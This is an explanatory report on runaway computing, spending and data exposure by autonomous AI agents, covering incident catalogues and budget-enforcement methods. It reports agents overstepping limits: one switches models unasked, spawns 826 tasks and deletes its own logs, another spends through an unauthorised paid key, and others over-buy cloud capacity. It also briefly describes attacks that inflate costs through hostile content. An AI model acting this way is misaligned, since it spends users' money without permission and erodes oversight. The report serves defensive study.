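# Safeguards on computing, spending and personal data for autonomous AI agents

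## What an autonomous agent is and what it consumes

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing its next steps and carrying them out with software tools. Programmers use agents to write code, and analysts use them to query company databases. Since September 2026, millions of people have also tried a personal agent, which acts for one person through that person's accounts, such as email, calendar and payments. Each step an agent takes uses computing that somebody pays for. In many steps the agent also reads personal data, some of it about people who do not know the agent exists. Safeguards therefore have to limit how much an agent computes and spends, as well as what it reads, keeps and passes on.

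*Minding Mindful Machines* (Berrick, 2025), a brief for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, traces the idea of an agent to the 1950s and notes that in the broadest sense even an automatic email reply counts as one. An automatic reply follows a rule that somebody wrote beforehand, but users give the recent kind of agent a goal without anyone specifying the steps. In Berrick's example, a business asks for a six-month sales forecast. The agent may decide it needs two years of past figures, search for them, and turn to other documents if the figures are missing or wrong. Nobody can say at the outset how many steps that will take or which files the agent will open.

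### The loop

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software around the model turns it into an agent by repeating four operations:

1. The software gives the model its context, which is all the text the model has to work from at that step. The context usually holds standing instructions, a list of available tools, the user's request and the history of the task so far.
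2. The model writes out a next step. Usually this is a tool call, meaning one request to outside software, such as a search, a payment or a database query.
3. The software carries out the call.
4. The software adds the result to the context and starts again.

The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call, or when something outside the model stops it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) credits a framework called ReAct with the basic pattern of alternating written reasoning with actions. Chatbots run on the same models, but *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains that the loop lets an agent keep acting when the user isn't looking.

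The model retains nothing about the task between steps, so the software has to send the history again in the context at each step. The agent can save information for later tasks in a store called memory. It can also start other agents, called sub-agents, and give them parts of the job. Each sub-agent runs its own loop with its own context.

### One errand, step by step

Suppose a user has a clinic appointment on Tuesday, and her friend Sam has offered to drive her there. A work meeting gets in the way. She tells her personal agent to move the appointment to next week and let Sam know. One plausible run looks like this:

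| Step | Tool call | Personal data involved | Cost besides the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the calendar for the appointment | The clinic's name, the time, and the rest of Tuesday's entries | A request to the calendar service |
| 2 | Search email for the clinic's confirmation | Her patient number, the reason for the visit, and an old test result that matched the search | A request to the email service |
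| 3 | Open the clinic's booking page | Her patient account and the free slots | Time on a cloud computer with a browser |
| 4 | Read next week's calendar | A week of plans, with the names of the people she is meeting | A request to the calendar service |
| 5 | Book a new slot | The new date and a receipt | A $25 fee for changing at short notice |
| 6 | Search her messages for Sam | Sam's recent messages, including Sam's own news | A request to the messaging service |
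| 7 | Send Sam the new date | Her appointment date, which now leaves her accounts | A request to the messaging service |
| 8 | Save a note to memory | "Sam drives her to the clinic" | Storage |

A ninth call to the model produces the final answer, "Done, you're booked for Thursday at ten", and the loop ends. The user sees only that sentence, but the agent has made eight tool calls and a payment, and has done a fair amount of reading.

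### What the steps use up

Companies measure and bill the use of a model in tokens. A token is a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. Because the software sends the history again at every step, the number of tokens grows faster than the number of steps. If the context starts at *b* tokens and each step adds *d* more, then *n* calls to the model take in

*n* × *b* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

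If an errand starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and request, and each step adds 2,000 (round numbers for illustration), the context holds 21,000 tokens by the ninth call. Across all nine calls, the model has processed 117,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. If the errand needs eighteen calls, the total is 396,000, so twice as many steps cost well over three times as much. Many companies reduce this cost by charging less for text the model has recently processed (caching), and agent software can cut or summarise old history, but a long run still tends to cost more per step than a short one.

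Some real prices come from OpenAI's *LifeVal*, a benchmark of 169 everyday tasks such as finding childcare and doing government paperwork. Park (2026), in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, extracted the data behind OpenAI's charts. At the highest reasoning setting and OpenAI's developer prices, one attempt at a task cost an estimated $9.65 with GPT-5.6 and $20.04 with the newer GPT-6 Astra. The models' average scores were 82.6% and 82.5%, respectively. Moving an appointment should cost much less, because the published examples include more demanding tasks, such as applying for food assistance in Texas, and lower reasoning settings are cheaper. Park notes that outsiders cannot reproduce the scores because OpenAI released neither the full task list nor the scoring method.

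An older set of figures shows the same pattern at lower prices. Princeton's *AssistantBench Leaderboard* covers 33 web tasks that each need several minutes of browsing. OpenAI's o3 got 38.8% right for $15.15, and GPT-5 got 35.2% right for $41.69. Those totals appear to cover the whole set, which would put the cost per task at about 46 cents for o3 and $1.26 for GPT-5. The accuracy gap means little because it is roughly one task in a single run, but GPT-5 cost nearly three times as much. On both benchmarks the more expensive model did no better, although part of the cost difference may come from token prices rather than the number of tokens used.

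### Runaway computation

Runaway computation is computing or spending that an agent continues beyond what its task needs or what its user authorised. Either condition can be met without the other. In the errand above, the $25 fee may have been necessary, but the user never said she would pay it. A user may also authorise a large budget, and the agent may spend most of it on checks the task never needed.

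None of this requires malice or an attacker. Suppose the clinic's booking page fails to load at step 3. Trying again is the obvious next step, and it is still defensible after a second failure. The loop itself has no count of attempts. After forty failures the context holds forty error messages and each new attempt takes more computing than the last, even though every step looked reasonable given the one before. Or suppose the clinic has no free slot next week. An agent that works in the background could check for a cancellation every five minutes indefinitely, because "move it to next week" contains no instruction to give up. An attacker can also provoke the same behaviour on purpose.

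Need is the harder of the two conditions to judge. GPT-5.6 matched its successor on LifeVal at about half the cost, so the successor's run spent more than the tasks strictly required, but nobody would call it out of control. Authorisation is easier to judge, provided the user or the company has set clear limits.

### Why a longer run gathers more data

Computing and data collection are linked because agents spend much of their computing on reading. For example, an agent that cannot find a clinic's confirmation email will widen its search and read more of the inbox.

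The agent also resends the old test result that turned up at step 2 to the model in all seven remaining calls, though the task never needed it. Copies also build up outside the context. Some agents take screenshots of the browser, and Berrick notes that these could reveal intimate details of a person's life. Agents may also produce logs of their actions and records of how the user interacts with them, which can legally count as personal data. If the agent gives the email search to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's context holds another copy of what the search returns.

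Lahjouji and Colaco conclude more broadly that an agent can expose information before it answers, in the searches it writes, the results it gets back, the details it passes to a tool and the notes it saves. When a model only answered questions, a company could protect privacy at one point by filtering the answer. They add that as an agent gains autonomy, more places need protecting and its user can observe less of its work. In the errand, a filter on the message "Done, you're booked for Thursday at ten" would miss any information the agent had exposed earlier.

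Spending and data collection are only loosely linked, however. An agent that reloads a broken page forty times spends money without learning anything new about anybody, while a very short run can take in a great deal of personal data. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card account can ingest the whole transaction history almost at once, and that withdrawing access later does not take back what it has seen. A spending cap will therefore limit data collection in some cases but not in others.

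### Who is involved

The user gives the agent its task and usually its access. The provider is the company that supplies the agent, such as Meta or OpenAI. A deployer is an organisation that puts an agent into use, such as an employer that gives one to its staff. The clinic would be a deployer if it used an agent to answer booking requests. The woman in the example gets her agent directly from the provider, so there is no separate deployer.

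A third party is anyone else whose data the agent handles or whom its actions affect, such as Sam and the people in next week's calendar. None of them chose the agent or saw its terms. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading a user's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote, whether or not they agreed to it. Providers present this use of other people's data as a feature. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, gives an example of good memory in which the agent recalls friends' dietary restrictions before it sends party invitations. Users also face risks, as when Muse gave a seller's home address to a stranger.

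### Muse and Dots

Personal agents reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, at first only for adults in the United States, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. Users message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta, each user's Muse runs on a dedicated virtual computer in the cloud with its own browser, and keeps working after the user closes the app. It asks for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. In the clinic errand, it would pause before paying the fee and very likely again before messaging Sam. It could do the reading without pausing, using the access the user granted when she connected her accounts.

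OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, agents built into ChatGPT. Each Dot works on a separate computer in the cloud, where it has a browser, and users can link it to any of over 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). Errands like the one above are close to a Dot's intended use, since CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements among its tasks.

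Within weeks of Muse's launch, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million were using it weekly in some way, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. In October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that Muse had passed 10 million users, a figure that Lichtenberg (2026) repeats in *‘Well, that’s true, but’*. The weekly counts better indicate how much work the agents do, because the total can include people who tried Muse once. Muse has a free tier, which Meta expects most people to stay on, and paid plans at $20 and $100 a month.

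OpenAI first offered Dots on its expensive plans. On 2 December it opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month and extended it to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Forlini gives no user count. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced on 7 December that Muse is also available in the EU, so European data protection law can apply to both agents.

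Both companies sell this at a flat price or give it away, but the computing behind it is expensive. Elon Musk called the cost of Grok Bot, SpaceX's rival agent, "unsustainably high relative to revenue" (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*). He suggested that users were reaching their limits sooner because the company was cutting back the agent's computing. OpenAI's head of consumer products described Dots as "on the compute heavy side". At LifeVal's highest setting, a single attempt with GPT-6 Astra would have cost more at developer prices than a month of the $20 plan. OpenAI has since begun sending tasks to smaller models, and says that its newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks.

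A subscriber sees little of this, because the monthly price is the same whether the agent tried the clinic's page once or forty times. The first sign of trouble may be a notice that the agent has reached its usage limit. A developer who pays by the token is charged for every attempt.

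## How an agent's computing and spending get out of control

Most documented cases of runaway computation come from software developers, who usually pay for each attempt and so eventually see a bill. Many describe what happened on issue trackers, the public pages where open-source projects collect complaints about their software. Khan (2026), who also built and tested software to enforce budgets, used these reports in *Token Budgets* to catalogue 63 confirmed incidents in which an agent overspent. Several larger losses came to light during 2026, including one of about $50,000 in under an hour.

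### Khan's catalogue of overruns

Khan, an independent researcher, looked for agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A project qualified if at least 1,000 people had starred (bookmarked) it and it had either a budget, cost or token-limit setting or an issue about overspending. Khan searched the 21 qualifying projects for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "token limit" and found 167 candidate reports. Khan kept the 110 that gave a dollar loss or a jump in token use, described a specific failure, or included an acknowledgement from the software's maintainers.

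In 63 of the 110, a user reported an actual overrun. Another 28 record gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 ask for a budget feature that did not exist, and 5 are borderline. Khan sorted all 110 by cause into eight clusters:

| Cause | Reports | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that the software hides or misreports | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
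| No overall budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Sub-agents that multiply | 11 | 6 |
| Settings for the model provider that the software silently drops | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflate token counts | 6 | 2 |

A second rater, who could not see the original labels, sorted the reports again. Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.837 for the type of case, such as an unfixed bug or a feature request, but only 0.44 for the cluster. The raters reliably recognised hidden costs and media problems but often disagreed about the rest. Some disagreement is to be expected because one incident can have several causes; a retry loop, for instance, also lengthens the context. The 27 retry-loop reports are therefore weak evidence that retry loops are the most common cause.

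The higher kappa does not fully confirm the figure of 63 either, because the raters chose between fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests, and the split into 63, 28, 14 and 5 is a separate grouping. Khan also warns that the line between a bug and a feature request is the hardest to draw, since a question like "Can we control X?" could be either.

The catalogue shows that overruns recur in software built by unconnected teams, but not how often they happen. Khan chose the projects partly because their users had complained about cost, and nobody counted the runs that finished without trouble. The catalogue also has no closed products. As a check, Khan read 186 issues from 20 popular agent projects selected without filtering for cost complaints. Twelve of the projects had qualifying reports, and the main causes appeared again. That makes it less likely that the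 search terms created the pattern, although only one person did the sorting, and 12 in 20 is a share of projects rather than of runs. Reports rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but many more people were using agents by then, and Khan does not treat the rise as a trend.

The largest loss in the catalogue is about $2,150. Khan notes that maintainers often fixed bugs within days, but found no case in which a fix arrived before the bug had cost a user money. The catalogue is a collection of users' complaints, so it would rarely contain such a case.

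### Retry loops

The agent that kept reloading the clinic's broken booking page was in a retry loop. Programmers normally limit the number of attempts in ordinary retry code. But an agent can reword a search or change a setting each time, so software that checks for repeated calls may miss the loop.

One such loop cost a financial-services company about $50,000, according to a Google Cloud report, Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). The company had assigned an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger, with direct access to read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It then tried repeatedly to force a correction, making more than 15,000 calls in less than an hour. Churchill (2026) sets out these details in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, and Pogorelec (2026)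 covered the case for the security news site Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

That is over four calls a second, at roughly $3 each. A single loop that waits for each answer would struggle to reach that speed, so some calls probably ran in parallel. The agent also disrupted live business transactions, because it could write to the databases as well as read them. Churchill emphasises that there was no attacker. The company is anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the figure against a bill.

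An agent can waste as much computing by waiting as by failing. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a "goal mode" that keeps it working until it reaches a stated goal. According to *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* (2026), by the software firm Relux Works, this mode restarts the model 0.03 seconds after every turn. An agent waiting for a slow job therefore checks on it constantly, rereading a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens each time. Of the firm's 3,808 recorded sessions, the 52 that used goal mode consumed half of all input tokens. These figures come from one firm, and not all of that half was waste, since people probably use goal mode for their longest jobs.

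### Growing context

The cost of a retry or a status check depends on how long the agent has already been running, because the model rereads the whole context each time. By the formula from the errand example, if the context starts at *s* tokens and each turn adds *k* more, *n* turns read

*sn* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

If an agent starts with a prompt of 2,000 tokens and adds 1,000 tokens per turn, it reads about 1.3 million tokens over 50 turns and about 126 million over 500. Ten times as many turns requires about 95 times as much reading because the second part of the formula grows with the square of *n*.

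People find total token use hard to estimate. In *Hitting Codex limits after a few prompts*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who had made 206 requests saw that the context had reached 149,000 tokens. The user multiplied the two numbers, got an upper limit of 3 million tokens, and was alarmed to find 18.5 million on the usage dashboard. The correct product is about 31 million, which would be the total if every request had carried the full context. If the context grew steadily from a small start, the total should be somewhat more than half of that, which is consistent with 18.5 million.

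Growth is often less steady than in the formula. Khan describes one image, stored in the context as text, that caused a 31-fold overflow. In another project, a component that monitored the agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in a single call.

Caching makes long runs cheaper, because the provider keeps a processed copy of the earlier text, but the cost still rises steeply as runs get longer. If cached text cost a tenth of the normal price, for example, the 500-turn run would cost as much as 13 million ordinary tokens instead of 126 million. The 50-turn run would also become cheaper, so the longer run would still cost about 73 times as much.

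The saving also depends on the provider's prices and the model. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol added a charge for writing text to the cache that GPT-5.5 did not have. His sessions with the newer model also used 2.25 times as many tokens, at the same listed prices for input and output. Three subscriptions that had covered about a week of very heavy work now covered about a day of moderate work.

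Software can slow the growth itself by replacing the history with a summary when the context reaches a set size, a step known as compaction. If the software in the same 500-turn run cuts the context to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 100,000, the run reads about 27 million tokens, including the calls that write the summaries. From there on, the total rises roughly in line with the number of turns. But a summary leaves things out, so an agent may have to reopen a file it has already read. The shortened history also no longer matches the cached copy, so the model has to process it afresh.

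Compaction itself can also get stuck in a loop. Khan's catalogue includes two reports of this in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one from a user who spent $235 in four days. In a forum post titled *GPT-5.6*, a Codex user counted 25,000 calls and 76 restarts in one session that produced no results, and suspected that the software was stuck restarting and summarising. The user had run larger jobs earlier that month without trouble.

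### Sub-agents that multiply

Sub-agents can save money. By the formula above, ten sub-agents that each take 50 turns read about 13 million tokens in total, compared with 126 million for one agent that takes 500 turns. The saving disappears if the sub-agents repeat each other's work, run for as long as a single agent would, or start sub-agents of their own. If an agent starts five sub-agents and each new sub-agent starts five more, there are 155 sub-agents after three rounds.

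Some products offer this kind of delegation as a setting, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultra mode, which divides a task among sub-agents that work at the same time. *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that early users used up a five-hour allowance in twenty minutes and a weekly one in ninety. OpenAI reports that Ultra raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 88.8% to 91.9%. That gain may justify the extra usage on a hard problem, but an agent could also use Ultra on an easy one.

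Long-lived sub-agents combine both problems, since each carries a growing context. In *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (2026), a development team writing as rulestack describes a single prompt that kept an agent running for 23 hours. Its 22 sub-agents used 2.34 billion of the tokens, or about 106 million each on average, which is close to what the formula gives for a 500-turn run.

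*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports the highest dollar cost, an estimated $78,000. On 10 July 2026, a Codex user asked for a check of the user interface in one part of a product. The agent, running on a pre-release version of Codex, created 826 child tasks and, without asking, switched from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultra mode. The work spread from the interface to back-end infrastructure, login systems, audits and release preparation. The user had no spending cap or alert.

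This figure is much less certain than the others. It is an estimate rather than an invoice, and the agent deleted most of its own logs, so nobody can reconstruct why it kept starting tasks. The token counts also seem too high for the price. One group of 104 tasks logged about 147.9 billion tokens, so even if the other 722 tasks had cost nothing, $78,000 would work out at only 53 cents per million tokens. The counters may include a lot of cached text or count some text more than once.

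Sub-agents that share a budget can together exceed its limit, because each may check the balance and find enough money before the others' spending is recorded. Khan associates this timing problem with the 11 reports in the sub-agent cluster.

### Oversized purchases of cloud capacity

An agent with access to a cloud account can rent computers as well as use tokens. Rental charges add up while the agent does something else, and they can continue after the agent has stopped. A limit on tokens would not cap these charges.

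In May 2026, an AI agent's spending got out of control while it was trying to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise the techniques behind internet routing. The network engineer Lan Tian documented the case in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, and InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) explains what the agent bought. The operator had given the agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline for scanning the network. Most DN42 members use small rented servers, but the agent concluded that it needed to scan at 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity in case of failure. It chose five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers to spread the traffic.

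The agent then made the purchase several times because it kept reapplying the template that described its equipment. The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours, with a bill of $6,531.30. People in the community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, so "bankrupted" in Lan Tian's title seems exaggerated.

A company running a commercial network might reasonably want speed and spare capacity, and the operator had not told the agent what the scan was worth. The agent had permission to buy almost anything AWS sells, but it bought far more than the task needed. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A more capable agent might well have chosen a smaller server, but the account would still have allowed it to rent the large ones.

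### Costs nobody can see

The DN42 operator noticed the spending when AWS charged the card. InfoQ explains that AWS's billing data, which its budget alerts depend on, can lag by up to 24 hours. That delay matters little when someone forgets to switch off a server, but the ledger agent spent about $50,000 in less than an hour.

Charges can also occur where the user isn't looking. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), a developer posting as dev112 describes dividing a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions, all running on a ChatGPT subscription and told to keep working until they finished. When one session reached its subscription limit, it wrote programs to send the work to OpenAI's developer service, which charges by the token. It used a key from a settings file in its working folder.

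In one day, these programs made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, at a cost of about $453. The agent's own log of model requests included none of these calls because separate programs had made them. The developer found the charges on the billing dashboard. The account had a $600 monthly limit, yet the bill for July came to $812.47. The programs could also use Google's Gemini models, but any charges they added to the developer's Google bill are hard to separate from those for normal use.

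This is one of the better-documented cases because the developer provided a billing export. The charges work out at about $7 per million tokens, around fourteen times the average that Cross's figures imply for the run with 826 tasks. The spending served the task, but the developer had not authorised it. The developer wanted the images analysed and had forbidden the agent to use the ChatGPT website, but had not thought to forbid the paid service. Another forum member observed that the agent had treated access to a paid key as permission to spend.

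Background features can use up an allowance without any request from the user. In *Codex Chronicle generated 572 background summaries overnight and consumed quota*, a user reports that the feature wrote about one summary a minute for long periods, even though the user had denied it permission to capture the screen. The user believes this was a bug. Khan points out that when models reason before they answer, providers bill for that reasoning although users cannot see it, and that a cap on the length of the answer may not limit the reasoning.

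Automatic payment gives users one less chance to notice how much an agent is spending. In *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, Lichtenberg (2026) interviewed Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, who had spent a weekend coding with Claude, partly from his phone. Jenkins had set his prepaid token wallet to buy another $1,000 of tokens whenever it ran out. He learned the weekend's cost when he checked his usage dashboard at dinner. Many of his employees have limits and must ask for more, but he had set none for himself.

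Jenkins blamed the agent's mistakes for much of the waste, though he also described cheerfully approving new directions that he later regretted. He was steering the agent for at least part of the weekend, so this was a milder case than the others. Lichtenberg also cites a survey by WitnessAI, an AI security company, in which 68% of US companies said at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. Projects go over budget for many reasons, so neither this survey nor Khan's catalogue shows how often such incidents happen.

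### How outsiders can raise the bill

An outsider can cause the same problems on purpose by controlling something the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or a tool's reply. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this. Useless text can stay in the context, where the model rereads it at every later step. A tool can return far more data than the task needs, or keep returning errors that prompt the agent to retry. None of these requires access to the user's account or to the software that runs the agent.

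A single bad page can be expensive because the model rereads it in every later turn. Suppose the 50-turn run above picks up 20,000 useless tokens in its tenth turn. Over the remaining 40 turns, they add 800,000 tokens and raise the total from 1.3 million to 2.1 million.

Deliberate attacks can do much worse. Chen and colleagues cite measurements in which attacks raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times and energy use by 100 to 560 times. The cost figure is a maximum, and a large multiple is easier to reach when the original query is cheap. It shows how far costs can rise when nothing stops them, but it is a poor guide to what a typical victim would lose.

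OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, calls the broader problem "unbounded consumption". The category also covers users who overload a service directly. OWASP placed it tenth in its 2025 top ten risks for applications built on language models.

In the DN42 case, Lan Tian describes an improvised attempt at this kind of attack, using "tarpits" on the scanning agent. Tarpits are traps that feed an automated reader endless text. However, the $6,531 bill was for AWS services, and the agent had chosen the oversized machines itself.

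Stolen credentials can produce similar bills without any agent going wrong. InfoQ reports that attackers used access keys stolen from a three-person agency, whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month, to run up $14,000 in model charges in a day. Such a theft stands out once the bill arrives, but an attack through content can be harder to recognise because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the agent may still complete the task correctly. A user who gets the expected result has little reason to ask why it cost so much.

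## Hard limits on steps, tokens and money

A hard cap stops the work when it is reached, while a soft cap only sends a warning. A warning would have done little to stop the ledger agent, which did its damage in under an hour. Developers can put a hard cap on steps, time, tokens or money. Step caps are the easiest to add, but they limit spending only indirectly. Money caps limit it directly, but the software has to calculate what a call could cost before making it.

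### Step caps and timeouts

A step cap ends an agent's run after a set number of passes through its loop, such as 25, and a timeout ends it after a set time. Few developers have to write either one, because agent frameworks (ready-made software for building agents) supply them. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) compared eight frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. All eight had a step cap and a timeout, but none had a budget in money.

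Even a crude timeout can prevent a large loss. Ye and Tan cite a case in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, which cost $47,000. A one-day limit would have ended that run ten days earlier.

Choosing a cap is hard because nobody knows in advance how many steps a task will take. A cap that is too low can stop the agent at a bad moment. In the clinic errand, a cap of six model calls would have ended the run after the agent paid the $25 fee but before it told Sam about the new date. A much higher cap avoids this but allows more waste.

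Steps also vary greatly in price. Khan tested the step caps of three frameworks on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a budget of about half a cent. In the worst case, the agent spent nearly 14 times the budget while staying within its step cap. The budget was so small that a few calls could exceed it, so the multiple would probably be lower with a realistic budget. Still, a step cap guarantees a maximum bill only if something also limits the cost of each step.

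### A limit has to cover the path that repeats

A program can contain a step cap and still run forever. Suppose a supervising agent asks a sub-agent to find a childcare provider in at most ten steps. Each time the supervisor rejects the result, it restarts the sub-agent with a new count of ten. Every run stays within the cap, but nothing limits the number of restarts.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a tool called IAL-Scan to find such gaps. (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop".) It examines a project's source code without running it, in three stages:

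1. It maps the model calls, tool calls, hand-offs between agents and limits. The map includes connections that a framework makes behind the scenes, which don't look like loops in the code.
2. It looks for paths that lead back to their own starting point and that call a model or tool, or add to the context, on each pass.
3. It checks whether an effective limit covers the whole path, and reports the path if none does.

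Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python agent projects. The code analysis flagged 340 possible failures. A language model, GPT-5.5, filtered these to 74, and two of the researchers then inspected each one. They confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. In the other six cases, the code had a working limit that the tool had missed.

One confirmed case of a loop with no limit is in a project called bisheng. Its code sends a conversation to a model and checks why the model stopped writing. If the reason was a web search request, the code adds the request and a reply to the conversation and calls the model again. The calls continue, each with a longer context, until the model stops requesting searches. The code has a break command, but it ends only the inner loop that handles individual requests, and nothing limits the outer loop.

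In another case, when the model in a sample assistant published by NVIDIA returns an empty answer, the code adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" and tries again, with no limit on attempts.

The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those scanned, but the true share is probably higher. Hou and colleagues found seven more failures when they checked the results of two simpler methods, and their tool cannot detect an agent that makes no progress for reasons invisible in the code. However, these are flaws in code, not recorded cases of runaway bills. The bisheng loop, for example, will usually end because the model stops requesting searches. The filtering also varied. Two repeat runs kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures, so a developer who runs the tool once could miss some.

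Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks set a default budget for the whole loop, instead of offering optional limits on its parts. A budget for the entire run has much the same effect, because every restart draws on it.

### Reserving money before each call

The obvious way to enforce a budget is to add up the cost after each call and stop when the total reaches the cap. The agent can then overshoot by the cost of the last call, which may be large if the context is long. Software can avoid this by treating the budget as a hotel treats a guest's credit card, holding the largest likely charge first and working out the real one later:

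1. **Quote.** Calculate the most the call could cost. This is the price of the input plus the price of the longest answer the model may write.
2. **Reserve.** Add the amount already spent, the amount reserved for other calls and the new quote. If the total is within the cap, set the quoted amount aside. If not, refuse the call.
3. **Call.** Send the request, with the maximum answer length attached so that the provider enforces it.
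4. **Settle.** Record the actual cost as spent and release the rest of the reservation.

If *B* is the cap, *S* the amount spent, *R* the amount reserved and *q* the quote, the software allows a call only when

*S* + *R* + *q* ≤ *B*.

As long as no call costs more than its quote, spending cannot pass the cap. The same method could work for other purchases. The clinic's $25 fee is fixed, so its quote would be exact. A rented computer is harder to quote because its cost depends on how long it runs. The software would need to reserve a maximum number of hours and switch the machine off when they ran out.

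Khan compared this method with five alternatives on a retry loop with a two-cent budget. Three were step caps and two checked the cost after each call. All five went over budget in all 30 runs, while Khan's version never did. Khan had set the model to answer as predictably as possible, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and are closer to one demonstration than to 30 independent tests. A further 160 runs with more varied answers also produced no overruns.

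### When two sub-agents spend at once

Reservations alone do not stop sub-agents that share a budget from exceeding it. Suppose the cap is $5.00, the agent has spent $4.20, and two sub-agents each want to make a call quoted at $0.50. If both check the balance before either reserves anything, each calculates a total of $4.70 and goes ahead. The two calls together may bring the total to $5.20.

To prevent this, the software has to check the balance and make the reservation as one indivisible operation, usually with a lock that admits one sub-agent at a time. The first sub-agent reserves $0.50, which brings the committed total to $4.70. The software refuses the second sub-agent's request because it would bring the total to $5.20. If the first call costs only $0.20, the software releases the other $0.30. The committed total falls to $4.40, and the second sub-agent can then retry successfully.

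Khan reproduced this race with three sub-agents that shared a tiny budget. In the table below, one unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each call was quoted at 31 units but cost 23.

| Method | Budget | Runs over budget | Calls allowed per run | Spent per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
| Shared budget, lock and reservation | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 3 | 23 |
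| Budget split in advance | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Budget split in advance | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 3 | 69 |

The lock prevented every overrun, but it also blocked work that the budget could have covered. Two calls would have used 46 units of the 60-unit budget, but their quotes totaled 62. Splitting the budget three ways gave each sub-agent 20 units, which was too little to start any call.

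The two split budgets used Khan's own method, written in the programming language Rust. Rust's compiler checks how a program handles each piece of data before the program can run. Khan made the budget a value that a program can pass on or divide but never copy. If a programmer gives the same budget to two sub-agents, or keeps using it after handing it over, the compiler rejects the program.

This protects against a programmer forgetting the lock, but doesn't make the cap itself any stronger. An ordinary lock also worked in every run, and Khan found that a four-line Python counter did just as well for a single agent. Few developers can use this approach at present because none of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust.

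### What reservations cost and what they miss

A quote has to assume the longest possible answer, so it is usually too high. Khan's standard method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. Adjusting the estimates based on earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1 times. Asking the provider for an exact count of the input tokens made the reservation almost equal to the cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every call. That delay might not matter much for an agent that makes nine calls, but it would for one that makes hundreds.

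High quotes leave part of the budget unused. In a trial with a real agent framework, Khan set a budget of five cents for 40 small tasks. The software completed 22, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks at the average cost, but it was less than the quote for one. The waste matters less with a larger budget, because the last unaffordable quote is a smaller share of the total.

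Hidden reasoning is a more serious problem because it can make a quote too low. Khan reports that providers may bill for 5 to 50 times as many reasoning tokens as visible ones, which can push the actual cost above the reservation and break the guarantee. Some providers let developers limit reasoning tokens separately, and Khan recommends using that limit as the main control and adding it to each quote.

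The method also depends on accurate reports from the provider, since the software settles each call according to the usage the provider states. Khan simulated what would happen if those reports were too low:

- When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 runs went over budget, and spending exceeded the cap by 14% on average.
- When it reported a fifth, every run went over, by 138% on average.
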